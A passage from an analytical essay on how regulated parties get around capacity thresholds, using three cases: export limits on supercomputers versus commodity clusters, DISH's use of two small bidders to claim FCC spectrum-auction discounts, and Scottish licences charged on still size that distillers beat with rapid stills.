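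Splitting normally sacrifices economies of scale, but with computers it had begun to gain them. The largest economies were now in making chips, and a factory that made hundreds of thousands of identical processors each year could sell them for far less than a company that made a few hundred custom ones. Avalon cost about $4 per MTOPS, while Silicon Graphics' four servers had cost about $72 per MTOPS, by their clustered rating, nineteen months earlier. Some of that difference reflects the general fall in prices, but S, the cost of giving up one large machine, had probably still become negative.

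J, the cost of joining the pieces, had also fallen. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, estimated that the network added only about 10 percent to a large system's hardware cost. A switch cost about $2,000 and an interface card about $1,500. The officials thought money was the only limit on any country's computing capacity up to about 50,000 MTOPS. One network supplier had installations in 17 foreign countries, including China, India and Israel.

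By December 2000, when GAO published its findings, builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by clustering readily available components, while the licence limit for China, Russia and India was 28,000. GAO's report included a picture of one such cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, but did not give its speed. Another Indian facility advertised a design that joined workstations with commercially available links. That facility was on the Commerce Department's Entities List, which names foreign buyers who present an unacceptable risk of diverting goods to weapons programmes.

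The fastest mass-market processors in August 2000 had ratings between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Simple addition shows how few of them a buyer needed:

- to pass 28,000 MTOPS, eight processors at 4,000 or ten at 3,000
- to reach 70,000 MTOPS, eighteen processors at 4,000 or twenty-four at 3,000.

If the CTP discount of 0.75 had applied, the larger cluster would have needed 23 to 31 processors. But officials did not add the machines together, because the rules did not treat computers joined by an ordinary network as a single machine. A buyer could order thirty desktop computers, each at about one-eighth of the limit, and no one had to apply for a license. There was nothing to conceal, so the expected penalty, pF, was zero unless the exporter had reason to suspect a weapons use.

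GAO called the control system ineffective for this reason. It also objected to how the administration had justified the new limit to Congress. In its August 2000 report, the administration chose 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The report discussed clusters but did not mention that existing ones already exceeded the proposed limit. A Lawrence Livermore analysis from February 2000 had warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

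### What clusters did badly

The MTOPS ratings overstated how much a weapons laboratory could do with a cluster. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that the skills to build a cluster existed worldwide, including in China and India, but that running one was harder. The owner of a home-made cluster had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically, such as scheduling hundreds of jobs and moving data between processors, disks and archives.

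Some problems are also hard to divide among processors. In a simulation where each point affects its neighbours, processors must keep exchanging results and sit idle while they wait. In October 1997, experts from computer companies and government agencies discussed how far clusters could replace supercomputers. They agreed that some national security problems would run easily on networked workstations, that others would need a major software redesign, and that for many no redesign would be enough. They expected a hostile state to need several years to write the software for a large cluster, by which time the best computers would be about ten times faster.

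The Cox Committee reported that well-tuned programs on a Cray, a traditional supercomputer with custom processors, ran at 80 to 90 percent of the machine's peak speed. Programs on parallel computers, which divide the work among many simpler processors, typically reached 10 to 20 percent. The table applies these percentages to the thresholds of 2000 for a rough comparison, although the thresholds were set in MTOPS, which is not quite the same as peak speed.

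| Machine | Rating (MTOPS) | Share of peak | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-type supercomputer at the limit | 28,000 | 80–90% | 22,400–25,200 |
| Manufacturer's parallel computer at the limit | 28,000 | 10–20% | 2,800–5,600 |
| Commodity cluster | 70,000 | 10–20% | 7,000–14,000 |

On these figures, the largest known cluster was slower in practice than a Cray-type machine rated at the limit. But it was faster than a parallel computer at the limit, and by the late 1990s most large computers on the market were parallel. The table may overstate the cluster's speed, since its network was slower than a manufacturer's own links, though the committee reported that the gap had narrowed to within 50 percent. The efficiency argument was therefore a good reason to keep controlling Cray-type machines, but a much weaker reason to require a licence for a manufacturer's parallel computer whose speed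 the buyer could match with desktops.

The software obstacle was also shrinking. Jeff Hollingsworth, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the committee that graduate and some undergraduate courses taught students enough to convert a single program to run on a cluster. The work could be easy or very difficult, he said, depending on how the program's data divided. The committee could not establish whether any commercial software was both ready for clusters and useful for defence work.

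The main study of whether controls could survive these changes was *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), from the Stanford group whose 1995 work had shaped the four-tier system. It set three conditions for an effective policy. There must be important security problems that people cannot solve properly without fast computers. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military ability to pursue them. The computers must have features that make control possible.

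The first condition was easy to meet. Of the military applications in the study, GAO counted 172 that ran on American computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The second was hard to judge, because the government gave the researchers few answers when they asked which countries could make productive use of such machines. The third was weakening as links improved and buyers could network smaller systems. The Bureau of Export Administration, summarising the study, noted that the level a government could control depended partly on how much buyers still needed the manufacturer's support.

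The Stanford study concluded that hardware controls were still viable, although much weaker than before, and that few applications strongly met all three conditions at once. It examined whether some level of computing remained controllable, whereas GAO examined whether the existing licence limit kept countries of concern below that limit, which by 2000 it plainly did not. The two findings could both be right if the limit was too low or measured the wrong thing.

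### A different measure in 2006

Officials could raise the threshold to the speed of the best clusters, one of twelve ideas for reform that GAO listed. The limit announced in January 2001, 85,000 MTOPS, exceeded the 70,000 that builders had reached. Counting processors would have been simpler than calculating MTOPS, but engineers could not agree on what one processor was. Remote monitoring needed the buyer's cooperation and could not show what a computer was working on. GAO wanted a panel of experts to compare the options. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of a study that covered more than which measure to use.

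In April 2006, adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced CTP as the measure, as member countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed in December 2005. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion decimal operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that CTP rated cheap machines built from standard microprocessors as equal to specialised ones of much greater military value. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips performed quickly for multimedia, and this could overstate the chips' scientific capability by as much as a factor of two.

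APP counts only high-precision decimal arithmetic and multiplies the speed by a weight that depends on the type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the custom kind in a Cray, which pass long lists of numbers through a series of steps like an assembly line. For other processors it is 0.3. A vector computer reached the new limit of 0.75 WT at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 / 0.9) and a non-vector one at 2.5 trillion (0.75 / 0.3), so the rule allowed commodity machines three times the raw speed. The bureau called the lower weight a rough approximation of relative performance across a range of applications. The three-to-one ratio was more cautious than the Cox Committee's percentages, which imply a ratio of at least four to one.

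The bureau said the 0.75 limit reflected the capacity of Chinese commodity clusters, some of which were then on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The government would no longer try to deny China performance that Chinese engineers had already reached with ordinary parts, and would instead control specialised machines that a cluster could not easily replace. The weighting was a sensible answer to splitting because it put the strictest limit on the capacity that was hardest to assemble from small pieces.

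It also tied the strictest part of the policy to a declining technology. When the Cox Committee examined the Defense Department's high-performance computing office in the late 1990s, fewer than ten of the office's forty machines were vector systems, and the office was phasing them out in favour of parallel ones. The limit for all other systems remained close to the performance of mass-market hardware. Chip manufacturers projected that an Itanium chip in production by the end of 2007 would score 0.0384 WT, so about twenty of them would reach the new threshold.

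## Radio spectrum: pooled channels, mass applications and front companies

The computer export rules added processors together when special hardware joined them, regardless of who owned them. American radio regulators have instead had to decide when several licence holders are really one business. One company bought small licences and joined them into a telephone network, investors entered licence lotteries in bulk, and a satellite television company financed $13 billion of bids by two newly formed firms that claimed a small-business discount.

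### What a licence fixes

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Judge Millett (2022), in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, gives this as the reason the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses specific ranges of frequencies, called bands. A licence typically also fixes the area, the maximum power and the kind of service. A telephone company could hardly run a national network on unlicensed frequencies, because anyone with a receiver could detect the signal. Companies that wanted more spectrum than the rules allowed therefore looked for ways to obtain more licences.

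Regulators also care about how much spectrum one company holds, since a company with most of the usable frequencies could keep competitors out. When Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences in 1993, it told the agency to avoid excessive concentration and spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses. For some years the FCC also capped how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in an area. Licence holders may also have to build a network. Under the licences that DISH's partners won, the holder had six years to offer a reliable signal to 40 percent of the people in its area, and later had to reach 75 percent or lose the licence.

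The amount of spectrum a company holds is a rough proxy for the service it can provide. A cellular network divides its territory into small cells, each with a low-power transmitter, so that the same frequencies can carry other calls a few cells away. Suppose a company has 70 channels. With one tall mast, it can carry 70 calls at once across a city. If it instead builds 70 cells and reuses all 70 channels in each group of seven cells, each cell gets ten channels and the network can carry 700 calls at once. Distributing transmitters this way is lawful and useful, since the company can serve ten times as many callers with the same spectrum.

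### Fleet Call joins the small pieces

Dispatch radio used spectrum less efficiently than cellular networks. A taxi firm or repair company reached its drivers over a few channels from one powerful transmitter, and many small operators held licences for such channels. Around 1990 Fleet Call, later renamed Nextel, bought large numbers of these licences and pooled the channels in a cellular network. The FCC issued only two cellular licences in each market, but it allowed Fleet Call to build its network without one.

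The capacity here was already in small pieces, and nobody had split it to get below a threshold. Fleet Call's main costs were buying out the owners and installing equipment to make the channels work together. In the earlier inequality, those costs are part of J, the cost of joining the units.

The purpose of the licences helps explain the FCC's tolerance. Fleet Call's channels were already used for mobile radio, so pooling them took nothing from other users, and a third network gave telephone customers more choice. A limit on the number of cellular licences did not reliably show whether a new network would do harm. A regulator worried about how much total capacity one company held would have had more reason to object.

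### Lotteries and multiplied names

In the 1980s the FCC awarded many cellular licences by lottery, which gave an advantage to anyone who could enter more than once. If 499 other people have each applied once, a single application has a 1 in 500 chance of winning. An investor who arranges fifty applications under fifty names has about a 9 percent chance (50 in 549). Some firms mass-produced applications for people who did not plan to run a telephone company, and winners could sell their licences to companies that did.

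This method increased the number of applicants without splitting the capacity itself. A limit of one application per person could not prevent it, because each applicant might be a real person with a real stake in the result, so the regulator would have had to find out which applicants had agreed to share their winnings.

Auctions removed this incentive. The highest bid wins, so entering under a second name does not improve a bidder's chances. But Congress wanted small businesses to win licences, and the FCC offered them discounts. That gave large companies a new reason to bid under someone else's name.

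### DISH and its two small partners

In November 2014 the FCC opened Auction 97, a sale of 1,614 licences for mobile services. Bidding lasted 341 rounds and raised more than $40 billion. A company with average annual revenue below $40 million could claim 15 percent off its winning bids, and one below $15 million could claim 25 percent. To stop large companies from bidding through small ones, the FCC used an aggregation rule based on control, which added the revenue of any business that controlled a bidder to the bidder's own.

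DISH Network, a satellite television company with about $13 billion in annual revenue, could not claim a bidding discount, but two companies it financed, SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless, claimed one. According to Judge Pillard (2017), in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, SNR was fourteen days old at the application deadline and Northstar was eight days old. Neither yet had officers or directors. DISH owned 85 percent of each and supplied about 98 percent of the money for their winning bids.

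The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed with the Supreme Court in 2023, gives the bids and discounts.

| Company | Licences won | Winning bids ($ billion) | Discount claimed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 357 | 5.48 | 1.37 |
| Northstar | 345 | 7.85 | 1.96 |
| Total | 702 | 13.33 | 3.33 |

Together they won 43.5 percent of the licences on offer, enough to cover the whole country.

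Before the auction, the companies disclosed that their capital came from DISH, and afterwards they filed their contracts, as the rules required. Eight parties, including losing bidders, asked the FCC to refuse the discounts. The FCC found no lack of candour and let the companies keep any licence they paid for at the full price. In the terms used earlier, it treated the arrangement as failed avoidance rather than evasion.

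DISH owned 85 percent of each company but had arranged its stake so that the companies could describe it as a non-controlling interest. A test of formal control would have allowed the discounts, so the outcome depended on de facto control.

### The six questions

In a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*, the FCC set out six questions for judging de facto control. In August 2015 it applied them to DISH's contracts and answered all six against the companies.

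1. **Who runs the business from day to day?** The contracts said that SNR and Northstar did. But they also made DISH the manager of almost everything, including tower construction, marketing, record keeping and contract negotiations. To dismiss DISH for poor work, a company had to prove a serious breach of contract in arbitration. To dismiss it without cause, the company had to give a year's notice and repay billions of dollars at a higher interest rate.
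2. **Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff?** Each company had a small budget and few employees. It needed DISH's permission to pay anyone more than $200,000 a year, which gave DISH a veto over senior hires. DISH also chose the manager who acted as its point of contact.
3. **Does the business have free use of its equipment?** The contracts promised "unfettered use" but required technology compatible with DISH's network. DISH had not yet chosen its technology, so the companies could not safely start building.
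4. **Who pays the expenses?** DISH had provided nearly all the money so far and agreed to provide what the companies needed later. They could borrow no more than $25 million elsewhere, a trivial sum beside the cost of a national network.
5. **Who receives the profits?** On paper the owners divided them in proportion to their shares. But the companies first had to repay their loans from DISH, and had little prospect of doing so in the foreseeable future.
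6. **Who makes the important decisions?** DISH had power over the choice of technology, the number of licences, the construction timetable, any sale of the business and the bidding strategy.

The third answer was the weakest. Small telephone companies often have to match a larger partner's technology so their customers' phones work on both networks, and the FCC itself had encouraged this. Pillard called the FCC's distinction "relatively thin" but accepted it, because a court reviewing an agency asks only whether its decision was reasonable.

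The contracts also contained a put option, a right to make DISH buy the owners' shares at a price that returned their investment plus a fixed annual gain. Each company could use it only during one 30-day period, at the end of the fifth year. Five years was also how long FCC rules made a small business wait before it could sell to a large one without repaying its discount. A company that did not use the option faced billions of dollars of debt due by the end of the seventh year, with little time to build a network that could earn the money. DISH could also block a sale to anyone else for ten years.

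The FCC had warned against this combination in 1994. Its example was an investor that lends to a small company on generous terms, with no payments for six years, and gives it a single chance to sell out when the payments begin. DISH's contracts followed almost the same pattern, which makes the put option stronger evidence of control than any of the management clauses. An investor may supervise a small company closely to protect its money, but it is harder to explain why the founders of a telephone company would sign contracts that made selling it to their lender the only safe choice.

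The companies' bidding also suggested that somebody was managing them as one. In round 238 SNR withdrew a bid that had led since round 77, which made it liable for an $11 million withdrawal payment ($8 million after the discount). In the next round Northstar took the lead for the same licence at a price $11 million lower. The companies' combined position was unchanged, but SNR's other owners had lost money and Northstar had gained it. No contract in the record provided for the companies to share such gains and losses. The bidding broke no auction rule, but it made little sense for two companies managed separately.

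### Did the rules change?

SNR and Northstar argued that they had followed the FCC's own practice. They had borrowed clauses from the contracts of Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, two small companies in earlier auctions that were also 85 percent owned by large investors. FCC staff had approved both companies' discounts without giving reasons, and SNR and Northstar said they should have been able to rely on approved contracts as a model.

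The appeals court gave two answers in August 2017. Unexplained decisions by staff did not bind the five commissioners who head the FCC. And the earlier contracts left the small companies with better prospects of independence:

- Denali needed only one licence to serve the Chicago area. It had ten years before its first loan payment, and its investor had no obligation to buy it out.
- Salmon's contract set a detailed timetable for building its network. If the investor fell behind, Salmon could hire another builder and charge the investor for it.

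The companies also cited FCC chairman Tom Wheeler's July 2015 testimony to Congress. He said the agency was judging control by "a totality of [the] circumstances test" that it had never applied before and had just written into new rules. Taken literally, this supported the companies' claim that the FCC had judged them by rules written after the auction. The court found the testimony too unclear to outweigh the FCC's written decision, which relied only on older rules and precedents. In its 1994 order, the FCC had already told applicants that it would look at all the circumstances.

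The complaint was stronger as a description of what FCC staff had tolerated. Denali's investor could veto salaries above $200,000, the same figure as in DISH's contracts, and could block outside loans above $5 million, a tighter limit than DISH's $25 million. The court concluded that SNR and Northstar should have expected the FCC might find that DISH controlled them, but had no fair warning that it would refuse them a chance to fix the problem. In an earlier case, FCC staff had let a company renegotiate its contracts to remove an investor's control. The judges upheld the finding of control and sent the case back so that SNR and Northstar could try to do the same.

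The FCC had argued that such second chances would encourage abuse. If bidders can claim a discount, wait to see whether anyone objects and then negotiate, they have little reason to comply at the start. The court did not dispute this, and said the FCC could refuse second chances if it gave bidders clear advance notice.

### New contracts, same answer

In June 2018 the companies filed revised agreements.

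| Subject | Original contracts | Revised contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Management | DISH managed both companies | Management agreements ended |
| Staff pay | DISH's permission needed above $200,000 | Companies decided |
| Technology | Had to be compatible with DISH's | Requirement removed |
| Debt to DISH | Billions of dollars each | $500 million each, the rest converted into preferred shares |
| Outside borrowing | No more than $25 million | No fixed limit, but DISH could block significant debt |
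| Leasing spectrum to others | Allowed in the ordinary course of business | DISH could refuse for any reason |
| Right to sell to DISH | One 30-day period | Two 90-day periods |

The FCC accepted that these changes had dealt with its concerns about staff and equipment, the second and third questions. It also saw some improvement in daily operations. But in November 2020 it again found that DISH had de facto control of the companies, because DISH still decided whether they could get money. They could not build a national network without large loans, which DISH could block. They could not raise much by leasing out their spectrum either, because the new contracts gave DISH a veto it had not had before.

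The preferred shares carried dividends of at least 8 percent a year. Any dividends not paid in cash increased the amount a company would owe if it sold to anyone except DISH. The $500 million loans fell due in 2025. By then, a company that had missed its first construction deadline would also have to reach 75 percent of the people in its licence areas. Selling to DISH removed these burdens and guaranteed a profit. The FCC therefore concluded that changing the length and number of the selling periods had made little difference.

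Carlyn Taylor, an economist hired by the companies, argued that they had realistic alternatives: building a network, leasing spectrum or selling capacity wholesale. She said they might prefer to remain independent if their licences rose in value faster than their obligations to DISH. The FCC replied that DISH could obstruct all three plans and that neither company had tried to earn money from its spectrum.

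The two sets of revisions were also suspiciously alike. Northstar had borrowed almost $2 billion more from DISH than SNR had, yet both reduced their debt to exactly $500 million. The companies said they made the same corrections because they had received the same criticisms. That could explain the similar clauses, but two independent companies with different debts would be unlikely to arrive at the same figure.

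The appeals court upheld the FCC again in June 2022. Millett found that the agency had wrongly said that old business plans, written under DISH's supervision, still bound the companies. The mistake did not affect the result, because the FCC's findings on finance and on the put option did not depend on it.

The companies again argued that the FCC had not given them fair notice, and again cited a staff decision that was awkward for the agency. In 2016, FCC staff had granted a discount to Advantage Spectrum, another small bidder with a large investor and restrictive contracts, without explaining why. The argument failed this time because SNR and Northstar had already received a long FCC decision and a court opinion about their own contracts. EchoStar, which now owns DISH, still maintains in its 2026 accounts that the companies had removed or significantly changed every clause the FCC had objected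 to. That may be true, but the FCC was judging the combined effect of the contracts, and a company could change every clause and still not be independent.

The later sales fit the FCC's prediction. In November 2021, SNR's owners used their right to sell to DISH, and Northstar's owners did the same the following year. These sales do not prove that DISH controlled the companies in 2014, especially since the companies had lost their discounts before the sales. But neither company became the independent competitor that the discount was meant to support.

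### What the attempt cost

After the 2015 decision the companies paid full price for 505 licences and defaulted on the other 197. The licences they gave up had cost $3.44 billion at auction, close to the $3.33 billion discount they had lost, so their spending on licences hardly changed.

| | Plan with discount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 702 | 505 |
| Paid for licences ($ billion) | 10.00 | 9.89 |
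| Default payment ($ billion) | 0 | 0.52 |
| Total ($ billion) | 10.00 | 10.41 |

The default rules could have made the outcome much more expensive. The companies owed the FCC any shortfall between their bids and the resale price of the 197 licences, plus 15 percent of the original or resale price, whichever was lower. They made an interim payment of $515.6 million in 2015, but the FCC did not hold the new auction until June 2026.

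The FCC and EchoStar settled a few days before bidding began. Under the FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), EchoStar would pay any shortfall that remained after counting both the new bids and the money already paid. The most it could owe was still about $2.92 billion, and Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Agrees to Drop Suit over AWS-3 Auction* (2026) described the potential liability as effectively unchanged. But EchoStar would owe less than under the ordinary rule if the auction raised an intermediate amount. If the licences had sold for $2.5 billion, it would have owed another $421 million under the settlement. Under the ordinary rule, it would have owed about $796 million by the formula in its own accounts, because the 15 percent was added to the shortfall.

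The auction raised enough that EchoStar owed nothing more. Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum* reports that seventeen companies qualified and that bidding lasted 22 rounds. In July, the FCC (2026) confirmed that the final settlement amount was $0 and that SNR and Northstar had no further obligations for their defaults, though the agency kept the $515.6 million.

A private company, Vermont National Telephone, had also sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims. According to the law firm Sidley's commentary, *DOJ Continues to Leverage Polansky in Seeking (c)(2)(A) Dismissals*, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, and a magistrate judge recommended dismissal. The settlement with the FCC did not release EchoStar from claims under the act.

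The gamble was therefore financially reasonable. Success would have saved $3.33 billion and failure cost $0.52 billion, so an attempt was worthwhile if it had more than about a 13 percent chance of success (0.52 / 3.85). This calculation excludes legal fees and uses the actual result of the second auction. In the worst case, if the 197 licences had sold for almost nothing, failure would have cost $3.44 billion and the attempt would have needed about a 51 percent chance of success. The penalty was for defaulting on bids, not for claiming the discount, so a bidder that could afford the full price would have risked no penalty, although it might have bid more than the licences were worth to it.

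The public lost the use of the spectrum. The FCC took back the 197 licences in 2015, and they made up most of what it offered in June 2026. Radio & Television Business Report's *FCC Cheers Close of 'Successful' Wireless Auction* (2026) described the spectrum sold that month as previously idle. The companies had also not used the licences they kept by 2020, five years after receiving them.

In 2015, the FCC capped small-business discounts. A cap reduces the profit from using a front company, however its contracts are written. But if each bidder has its own cap, a large investor can gain more discounts by backing several small companies, so the FCC still has to work out who controls them. Regulators of power plants and factories face a similar question about common control, as would any regulator that set a compute threshold for each owner.

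## Scottish distilleries: licences charged on the size of the still

The dispute over DISH was about who controlled the licences. Scottish tax officials in the 1780s had an easier job, because they could find each licensed still and measure how much it held. They taxed that capacity, and distillers responded by making far more whisky in stills of the same size. In the Highlands, the mountainous north and west, Parliament later banned small stills, and unlicensed ones supplied most of the market.

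### A yearly charge per gallon

A distiller ferments grain and water into a weak alcoholic liquid called wash, boils it in a copper still and condenses the stronger vapour. Parliament first tried taxing the wash, and in 1784 it charged distillers in the Lowlands, the south and east of Scotland, 5d a gallon, presuming that 100 gallons of wash made 20 gallons of spirit. (A pound was 20 shillings, or 20s, and a shilling was 12 pence, or 12d.) According to *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914* (Glen, 1969), distillers enriched the wash with a secret sugary mixture called bub to get more spirit from each taxed gallon. They also complained that officials watched their still-houses day and night. Landowners supported them because distillers bought their tenants' barley.

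In 1786 Parliament replaced the Lowland wash duty with a yearly licence, charged on each gallon the still could hold. Whisky Magazine gives the rate as 30s, while *1786 Wash Act*, a local history page about the Kennetpans distillery, gives £2 10s. The same page says the charge assumed that a distiller could empty a still only about seven times a week. *Distillation*, an article in the 1823 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, says the licence appealed to the tax office because, once officers had measured the still and collected the money, they had only to visit occasionally to check that nobody had substituted a larger one.

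### How to empty a still in three minutes

Traditional stills were deep, and a single run could take a week. Around 1788 John and William Sligo, who refined spirits in Leith, followed an Englishman's suggestion and built a wide, shallow one. They kept the design secret for about a year before other distillers copied it.

1. Distillers spread the liquid over a larger fire. An 80-gallon still was 54 inches across and only 8 inches deep. If it had been as deep as it was wide, it would have measured about 29 inches each way, so the shallow shape gave the fire about three and a half times as much copper to heat.
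2. Machinery dragged iron chains around the bottom to stop the solids in the wash from sticking and burning.
3. A plate near the top broke up the froth, which allowed the distiller to put in more wash without it boiling over. A piece of soap helped too.
4. The furnace had a 60-foot chimney with two separate walls, because the heat quickly destroyed chimneys whose walls touched.

Some distillers also heated the wash before putting it in the still. None of this increased the capacity that officers measured. The size of a still, like the MTOPS rating of a computer, was easy to calculate but a poor guide to what its owner could do with it.

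The Treasury soon complained that Scottish distillers were emptying their stills "upwards of forty times a week". According to Kennetpans, John Stein's Canonmills distillery could empty its still that many times in twelve hours. House of Commons committees chaired by Sylvester Douglas investigated in 1798 and 1799 and published *Reports respecting the distilleries in Scotland*. Glen cites an eight-gallon still from the inquiry that workers emptied and refilled in under five minutes. Parliament then based the licence on one run every eight minutes, but by 1815 distillers could complete a run in three and a half minutes with an 80-gallon still and in two and a half with a 40-gallon still.

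### The tax rises and the tax per gallon falls

Parliament kept raising the charge. The table combines Glen's figures with the Lowland rates in Dietz (1997), *The Politics of Whisky*, and takes the 1786 Lowland figure from Whisky Magazine.

| Year | Lowland licence per gallon of still | Highland licence per gallon of still |
|---|---|---|
| 1786 | 30s | 20s |
| 1788 | £3 | |
| 1793 | £9 | 30s |
| 1795 | £18 | £2 10s |
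| 1797 | £54 | £6 10s, or £9 near the Lowlands |
| 1799–1800 | £108, plus duties on output | £6 10s, plus duties on output |

Faster stills were only one reason for the increases. According to *Parliamentary Proceedings*, a report of the debates, Prime Minister William Pitt said he proposed the 1795 increase to bring the Scottish duty closer to the English one. He also hinted at another increase in a later year, which gave distillers notice that working their stills faster would become even more valuable.

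Suppose a distillery works 300 days a year and gets 20 gallons of spirit from 100 gallons of wash. At one run a day, each gallon of still capacity makes 60 gallons of spirit a year (300 × 0.2). A 30s licence, or 360d, then costs 6d per gallon of spirit, which is what Glen says the 1786 charge was meant to raise. In general:

tax per gallon of spirit = yearly licence per gallon of still / (60 × runs a day)

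| Runs a day | 30s licence (1786) | £9 licence (1793) | £54 licence (1797) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6d | 36d | 216d |
| 6 | 1d | 6d | 36d |
| 36 | 0.17d | 1d | 6d |
| 180 | 0.03d | 0.2d | 1.2d |

The licence rose 36-fold in eleven years. A distiller who had by then reached 36 runs a day, one every 40 minutes, paid the same tax per gallon of spirit as at the start. Distillers actually paid more than the table shows, because they could not fill a still to the brim and had to distil the spirit twice, but the proportions are similar.

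The increases were much harder on slow distillers. At one run a day, the 1797 licence came to 18s a gallon, when licensed spirits had sold for about 7s a gallon a few years before. Distillers had to speed up or close, and Whisky Magazine reports that fewer than a dozen Lowland firms could afford the new equipment. Even for those firms, the later improvements may not have added much profit, according to *Distillation*, because rapid distilling used so much fuel.

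The committees of 1798 and 1799 proposed keeping the licence but having officers follow the liquid through every stage and compare the duty paid with the spirit made. Parliament adopted part of this plan. In the Highlands, it treated the £6 10s licence as payment for 52 gallons of spirit, or 2s 6d a gallon. Distillers paid extra for anything above that, so the licence became largely an advance payment of a tax on output.

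A faster still no longer saved tax unless the distiller illegally hid the extra spirit, and Glen reports that many did. Run times continued to fall until 1815, which suggests that officers missed much of the surplus or that the duty on it was too low to discourage fast distilling. *Distillation* gives 1815 as the licence's last year, though Glen dates its final abolition to 1817. Distillers abandoned the rapid method after the licence ended, which is good evidence that they had used it because of the tax.

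### Small stills in the Highlands

Highland distillers had paid by capacity since 1784, at lower rates and with no malt tax. In return they had to use local grain and sell their whisky north of a boundary called the Highland Line. Parliament also limited the size of their stills, to 40 gallons according to Glen or 20 according to Dietz. The boundary was awkward to police. In Elgin it ran along a street, so people on one side could not legally buy the cheaper whisky sold on the other.

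By 1797 a Lowland licence cost at least six times as much as a Highland one, and Highland distillers smuggled whisky south, sometimes with armed guards. Lowland distillers were the main source of reports about this smuggling and had reason to exaggerate, as Dietz notes. But the licence figures also suggest that the Highlands were supplying more than their own market. In 1795 Highland distillers held licences for more than 12,500 gallons of still capacity, compared with 9,500 in the Lowlands.

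In 1814 Parliament took the opposite approach and set a minimum size. Lowland stills had to hold at least 2,000 gallons, and Highland ones several hundred. A minimum size gives inspectors fewer sites to watch, but few Highland distillers had enough money or barley for such a large still. General David Stewart of Garth, a Highland landowner, called the law a "complete interdict". He thought one still of the required size would use more than a county's spare grain. The Treasury reduced the Highland minimum to 200 gallons, and in 1816 Parliament reduced it to 40.

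Farmers who could not license a small still could buy one illegally. Robert Armour, a coppersmith in Campbeltown, kept records of the stills he sold between 1811 and 1817. Glen judges from them that most illicit stills were too small for a licence even under the 40-gallon minimum. But the size rule was only part of the problem. Nobody in Campbeltown took out a still licence between 1797 and 1817, although the surrounding district had hundreds of illicit stills, so the trade had become illegal long before 1814. High duties and the ban on selling in the south had already made the licence unattractive.

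The stills belonged to many separate households and nobody had divided up a large distillery, so this was distribution rather than splitting. Small stills were easier to hide, though they were not exempt from the law. The households lost few sales by using them, because buyers preferred their whisky. In the inequality from the first section, S was low and J was zero, because each still could work alone.

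Tax rules helped give illicit whisky its better reputation. Licensed distillers used unmalted grain to save malt tax, and the law made them brew a stronger wash than they wanted. Glen also blames rapid distilling for spoiling the licensed product. *Distillation* blames the strong wash instead, and says quickly distilled spirit could have all the flavour of the best Highland whisky. Around 1820, smuggled whisky cost as little as 4s 6d a gallon at the still, while weaker licensed whisky cost 9s or more.

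### What the seizures show

In 1782, officials seized 1,211 illicit stills in the Highlands and 819 in the Lowlands. They made 859 detections in 1798, and Glen thinks four or five times as many stills escaped. Just Whisky's *1823 Excise Act*, an auction house's history page, reports up to 14,000 seizures a year in the early 1820s and 6,278 prosecutions in 1822.

These figures do not show how many stills existed. Seizures, detections and prosecutions are different things, and all three rise when officers search harder. The government also paid rewards for detecting illicit distilling, and Glen says these rewards led to abuses. Small stills were cheap to replace, so one distiller could account for several seizures.

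Consumption is probably a better guide. In 1823 a government revenue commission estimated that Scots were drinking about 5 million gallons of spirits a year but paying duty on only 2.4 million, which would mean that slightly more than half was untaxed.

### Taxing the whisky instead

The Excise Act of 1823 charged every distiller £10 a year for a licence and a duty of about 2s 5d on each gallon of spirit, down from 5s 6d in 1817. The act kept the 40-gallon minimum, allowed a weaker wash and let distillers store whisky before paying duty on it.

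A distiller who made 1,000 gallons under the new system owed about £131, of which £10 was the licence. Making 2,000 gallons in the same still raised the bill to about £252. Distillers therefore no longer had a tax reason to prefer one shape of still to another. To collect the duty, however, officers had to measure each distillery's output, which they had not needed to do under the capacity licence.

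The number of licensed distilleries rose from 111 in 1823 to more than 240 in 1825. Legal production grew from 3.3 million gallons in 1822 to 5.9 million in 1824 and 8.2 million in 1825. If all the output of 1824 was taxed at the new Scottish rate, the duty raised about £710,000, slightly more than the £687,000 the commission had reported at the old, higher rates. Production rose by 4.9 million gallons between 1822 and 1825, nearly twice the commission's estimate of untaxed drinking. Unless that estimate was far too low, smugglers turning legal cannot account for the whole increase, and people must also have been drinking or exporting more.

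Detections of illicit distilling fell to 692 a year within a decade and to below 200 within two decades. Enforcement had become stricter, so illicit distilling itself probably declined.

### Lower duty, heavier fines and landlords

The reform came just after a crackdown. An 1822 act set a £200 fine for possessing a still that officers had not measured, and made landowners liable if they knowingly allowed illicit distilling on their property. Local magistrates had usually imposed much smaller fines than the law required. When magistrates in Banffshire refused to apply the new minimum of £20, the tax office took the cases to a court in Edinburgh, which imposed penalties of £100 to £300. Glen considers this enforcement decisive in the short run, but Dietz gives more credit to the 1823 act because it removed the incentive for fraud.

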